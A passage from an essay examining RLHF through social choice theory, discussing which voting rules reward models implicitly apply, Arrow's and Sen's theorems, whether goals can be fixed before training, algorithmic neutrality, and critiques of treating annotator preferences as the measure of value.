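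Some of the effects in earlier sections are plain errors, because everyone affected could accept the same correction. Others are not:

| Effect | Could everyone affected accept the same correction? |
|---|---|
| Shared weights reverse a unanimous preference | Yes |
| Training drops one of two equally correct answers | Usually |
| A small β makes a 55–45 vote almost unanimous | Perhaps on a question of fact, but not on one of taste |
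| Borda puts the long answer above the short one | No |
| The reference policy makes the long answer nine times as likely | No, if both answers are equally good |

Even a shared error may have no neutral fix. In the earlier example with length and warmth, rescaling the comparisons restored the unanimous preference but reversed a two-thirds majority on another pair.

As An and Du say, the lesson of the theorem is that a voting rule is already in place, often unintentionally, not that Borda is bad. Developers can decide whether to keep the rule only once they know about it.

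### Training is not an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, give reasons to be careful with the voting analogy. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks them all. In RLHF, annotators see a few samples from an unlimited range of prompts and responses, nobody guarantees which annotators judge which samples, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the model. RLHF also has to produce a function that scores text nobody has seen, whereas an election produces a winner.

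Some standards for voting rules, such as the requirement that a candidate whom most voters rank first must win, therefore have no clear meaning in RLHF. Others have to be adapted. Dai and Fleisig propose a version of Condorcet consistency for reward models, which they say captures the idea of majority preference. However, their definition requires one response to score higher than another when its average utility is higher by some margin. In the Pell Grant example, most customers would rather skip the paragraph, but including it raises average utility. With a small enough margin, their definition therefore requires the response that most customers like less to score higher. This replaces a majority standard with a welfare standard, which is itself a normative change.

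These differences weaken any claim about exactly which rule a deployed model follows, but a reward model still aggregates preferences, because it has to give each response one score however its annotators voted. Departures from the idealised case can also be worse than Borda, as when a linear reward overrides a unanimous preference. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the theorems. Ali and colleagues, for example, changed how toxic their models were just by changing how they combined the ratings. A developer who can't say which rule a model follows still affects the same users, and has less justification to offer them.

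### Could developers state the goal first?

Another way to separate ethics from engineering is to settle the goal before choosing an algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts a version of this idea that he calls the "simple thesis": researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. He argues that the normative and technical parts of alignment are connected.

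A training method may suit some moral theories better than others. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, which resembles act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. It is less clear how to train a system to satisfice, meaning to make sure that people have enough of something without maximising it. Rights are harder still, because they are supposed to resist being traded against other benefits. If a reward model subtracts five points for revealing someone's home address but adds six for the helpfulness of doing so, the response that reveals it still scores higher. In Kantian and contractualist theories, whether an action is right depends on whether people could accept the reasons for it, so a system that follows these theories has to understand reasons.

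Later work has loosened these limits. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues gives every response above a threshold the same probability, which is a kind of satisficing. The harm floors of Wojtowicz and colleagues stop a model from lowering anyone's welfare below a set level. Language models can now discuss reasons at length, although comparison labels still don't record any. Gabriel's original claim was cautious and has held up. He claimed that methods may influence which values we can encode, and that researchers who want a technology open to many values have to design for it.

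*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes the strongest case for separation. Suppose missing a case of a disease is four times as harmful as a false alarm. A doctor who knows the probability of disease should treat whenever it exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A developer could instead build this ratio into training by weighting missed cases four times as heavily and treating whenever the model's output exceeds 50%. If the model's information were fixed, the two approaches would lead to the same decisions.

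However, training with weights changes what the model learns, because the weights interact with the penalties developers usually add to pull predictions towards the middle. In a bad case, the model gives patients with a 10% risk and patients with a 30% risk nearly the same score, and nobody can separate the two groups afterwards, whatever costs they assume. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained only to report accurate probabilities is at least as useful for every decision that aims to maximise expected utility.

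With the usual weighted loss, the guarantee covers weights of 0.25 and 1 but not weights of 1 and 4. Both pairs express the same preference, but larger weights also give the model more incentive to learn. The result also assumes that users can work out the best decision from the probabilities. If that takes too much effort, building the preference into training can be better. Gans treats RLHF as an example of this approach, which helps when the goal is stable and correct but is less flexible when goals differ or change.

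The same reasoning supports keeping annotators' labels separate for as long as possible. Majority-vote labelling discards dissent before anyone has chosen a goal. A developer who keeps every label and records who gave it can try several rules for combining them.

But this makes the normative choice visible without removing it. Gans's theorem concerns what one decision-maker should learn, and doesn't determine whose costs to use when patients and doctors disagree. A stated goal also has to be implemented correctly. Maximising average utility requires information that comparisons often lack, and protecting the worst-off requires defining the groups and each group's starting point. An and Du describe research in which neural networks learned to imitate voting rules accurately, yet often violated the rules' defining principles on unfamiliar elections.

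Stating a goal also leaves open who has the authority to set it. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) separates three questions about a system that recommends one option to a group: whether it can apply a given rule correctly, which rule it uses when nobody specifies one, and who has the authority to choose the rule. A model that gives a single recommendation without being told which rule to use has settled which rule is used, even if it could have applied any rule on request.

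### What Arrow's theorem shows

If every rule takes a side, one might hope to find a rule that is better than the rest by any reasonable standard. Arrow's theorem limits that hope. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to RLHF. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and considers four requirements:

- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
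- **Independence:** the collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z.
- **No dictator:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.

No rule can meet all four for every possible set of individual rankings.

An example from Mishra shows the difficulty. Suppose 30% of annotators rank X over Y over Z, 45% rank Y over Z over X, and 25% rank Z over X over Y. Y wins if we count only first places. If we eliminate Z, which has the fewest first places, and recount, X beats Y by 55 to 45. (Mishra's text matches these two results to the wrong rules.) Head-to-head votes produce no overall winner, because the majority preferences are not transitive: X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

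Borda violates independence instead. In the running example, it ranks the long answer B above the short answer A. Suppose the 45 who prefer B moved C, the clumsy version of B, from second place to last. No one's preference between A and B would change, but A's total would rise from 1.10 to 1.55 while B's stayed at 1.45, so A would rank first. A linear reward model can also violate the Pareto requirement, which Arrow's theorem does not justify.

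Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI through RLHF while respecting democratic norms. This is looser than the theorem, which is that no rule has all four properties. It doesn't follow that all rules are equally good or that the choice between them is arbitrary. The theorem also has limits. Majority rule has all four properties when there are only two responses. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes can't form a cycle if the number of annotators is odd and each annotator prefers responses closer to their own ideal length.

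Arrow's theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input. If developers knew everyone's utilities on a common scale, ranking by average utility would meet all four requirements. Conitzer and colleagues point out that social choice theory has since studied many other inputs, including utilities, approvals and grades. So part of the problem comes from asking people only for comparisons.

Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding that public input can't work, because which requirements matter depends on the decision. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that Borda often works well but that key normative decisions might call for majority rule. By that standard, Borda might suit a choice between explanations of a mathematics problem better than a choice about how to discuss a conspiracy theory.

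Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, whose best-known example involves a prude, a libertine and one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides whether to read it, only the libertine does, yet both would prefer that only the prude read it. Mishra infers that democratic RLHF can't respect the private preferences of more than one annotator. But the conflict arises because each character cares about what the other reads. A model can respect all its users' choices if they care only about their own answers and it can answer each one differently.

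Mishra proposes that developers disclose their voting rule in the document they publish with a model. That would help, but disclosing only "Borda" would be incomplete. In the running example, changing the pool of responses, the reference policy or β can change which answer the model usually gives, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

### Can an algorithm be neutral?

In voting theory, a rule is neutral if it treats all options alike, and anonymous if it treats all voters alike. Borda and Copeland are both neutral and anonymous, but they pick different winners from the same 100 annotators, so these kinds of fairness don't determine which option wins.

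A neutral outcome is harder to find. A model that can't tell who is asking has to disappoint some of the 100 annotators, even if it picks between the answers at random, and leaving it untrained preserves the tendencies of the reference policy. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that no technology used at scale is value-neutral, since each makes some outcomes more likely and others less so. This is true, but equally so of bridges and learning rates. The narrower working test here is whether sound alternatives would favour different people.

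By this test, preference learning can be neutral when people agree or when each user can have their own answer without affecting anyone else. In other cases, developers can be open about the side they take. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* extends this openness to safety limits, which also remove some views from consideration. It recommends reporting what the limits exclude, who set them, and whether they suppress some populations more than others.

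### Are preferences the right thing to measure?

All the rules compared so far start from preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this starting point deserves more scrutiny than the choice between rules. They call it preferentism, a group of views that people act to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of many people.

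They point out that RLHF labels are often not preferences in this sense. Annotators answer questions such as how well a response follows instructions, so they judge it against a standard instead of saying what they would like for themselves. A 55–45 split is then more like a divided jury than a clash of interests. This weakens the claim that a voting rule favours some annotators over others, because the annotators may have nothing at stake. But the rule can still harm other people, because if most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, a majority vote will train the model to miss it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, either because they have a stronger claim or because they know more about it.

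Whether to count annotators' answers equally also depends on what they are asked. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Counting their answers equally makes sense for measuring enjoyment, but less sense for deciding whether developers should offer such a model, since one might give copyright holders a veto over that decision.

Later critics have extended this argument. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes preference rankings as records of what people clicked in a particular context, which don't by themselves establish what a model ought to do. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of a survey of millions of people about self-driving car accidents, in which respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people, a view that is common but hard to defend.

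Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and do not include the reasons behind them. Economists have tried to filter out the distortions, for instance by counting only informed preferences, but someone has to decide what counts as informed. Edelman and colleagues also note that nobody can ask about every comparison. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to know which trade-offs would reveal it, such as honesty against kindness. In the experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, for example, sets of independently sampled answers rarely included one that expressed traditional values.

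In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They selected the papers by searching for work that cites four early papers, three of which helped to establish RLHF. The result therefore applies more to research that grew out of RLHF than to alignment research in general.

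As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards suited to a system's role, such as those of a good assistant, which the affected people would negotiate. Where actual agreement isn't feasible, they suggest asking what people would agree to. One advantage is that people can debate a written standard more easily than a loss function. *Position* (2026), which defends explicit principles over preference aggregation, likewise describes the norms embedded in RLHF as largely invisible to the public. It also warns that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination.

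Even annotators who accept the same standard of helpfulness can disagree about whether the short answer or the long one meets it, and developers then have to combine their judgments. Similarly, someone has to decide what people would hypothetically agree to.

The risk of relying on preferences depends on the prompt. For the length of an answer, what people prefer is most of what matters, so the main normative choice is how to combine their preferences. If 55% of annotators share a misconception about a medicine, counting their preferences at all is a larger mistake than choosing the wrong rule, and neither Borda nor Copeland would fix it. The Pell Grant example involves both problems. Low-income students who know about the grant want to read about it, but a majority outvotes them. Those who have never heard of it may not realise that the shorter answer is missing anything, so even a rule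 that gave their votes extra weight could select an answer that omits the grant.
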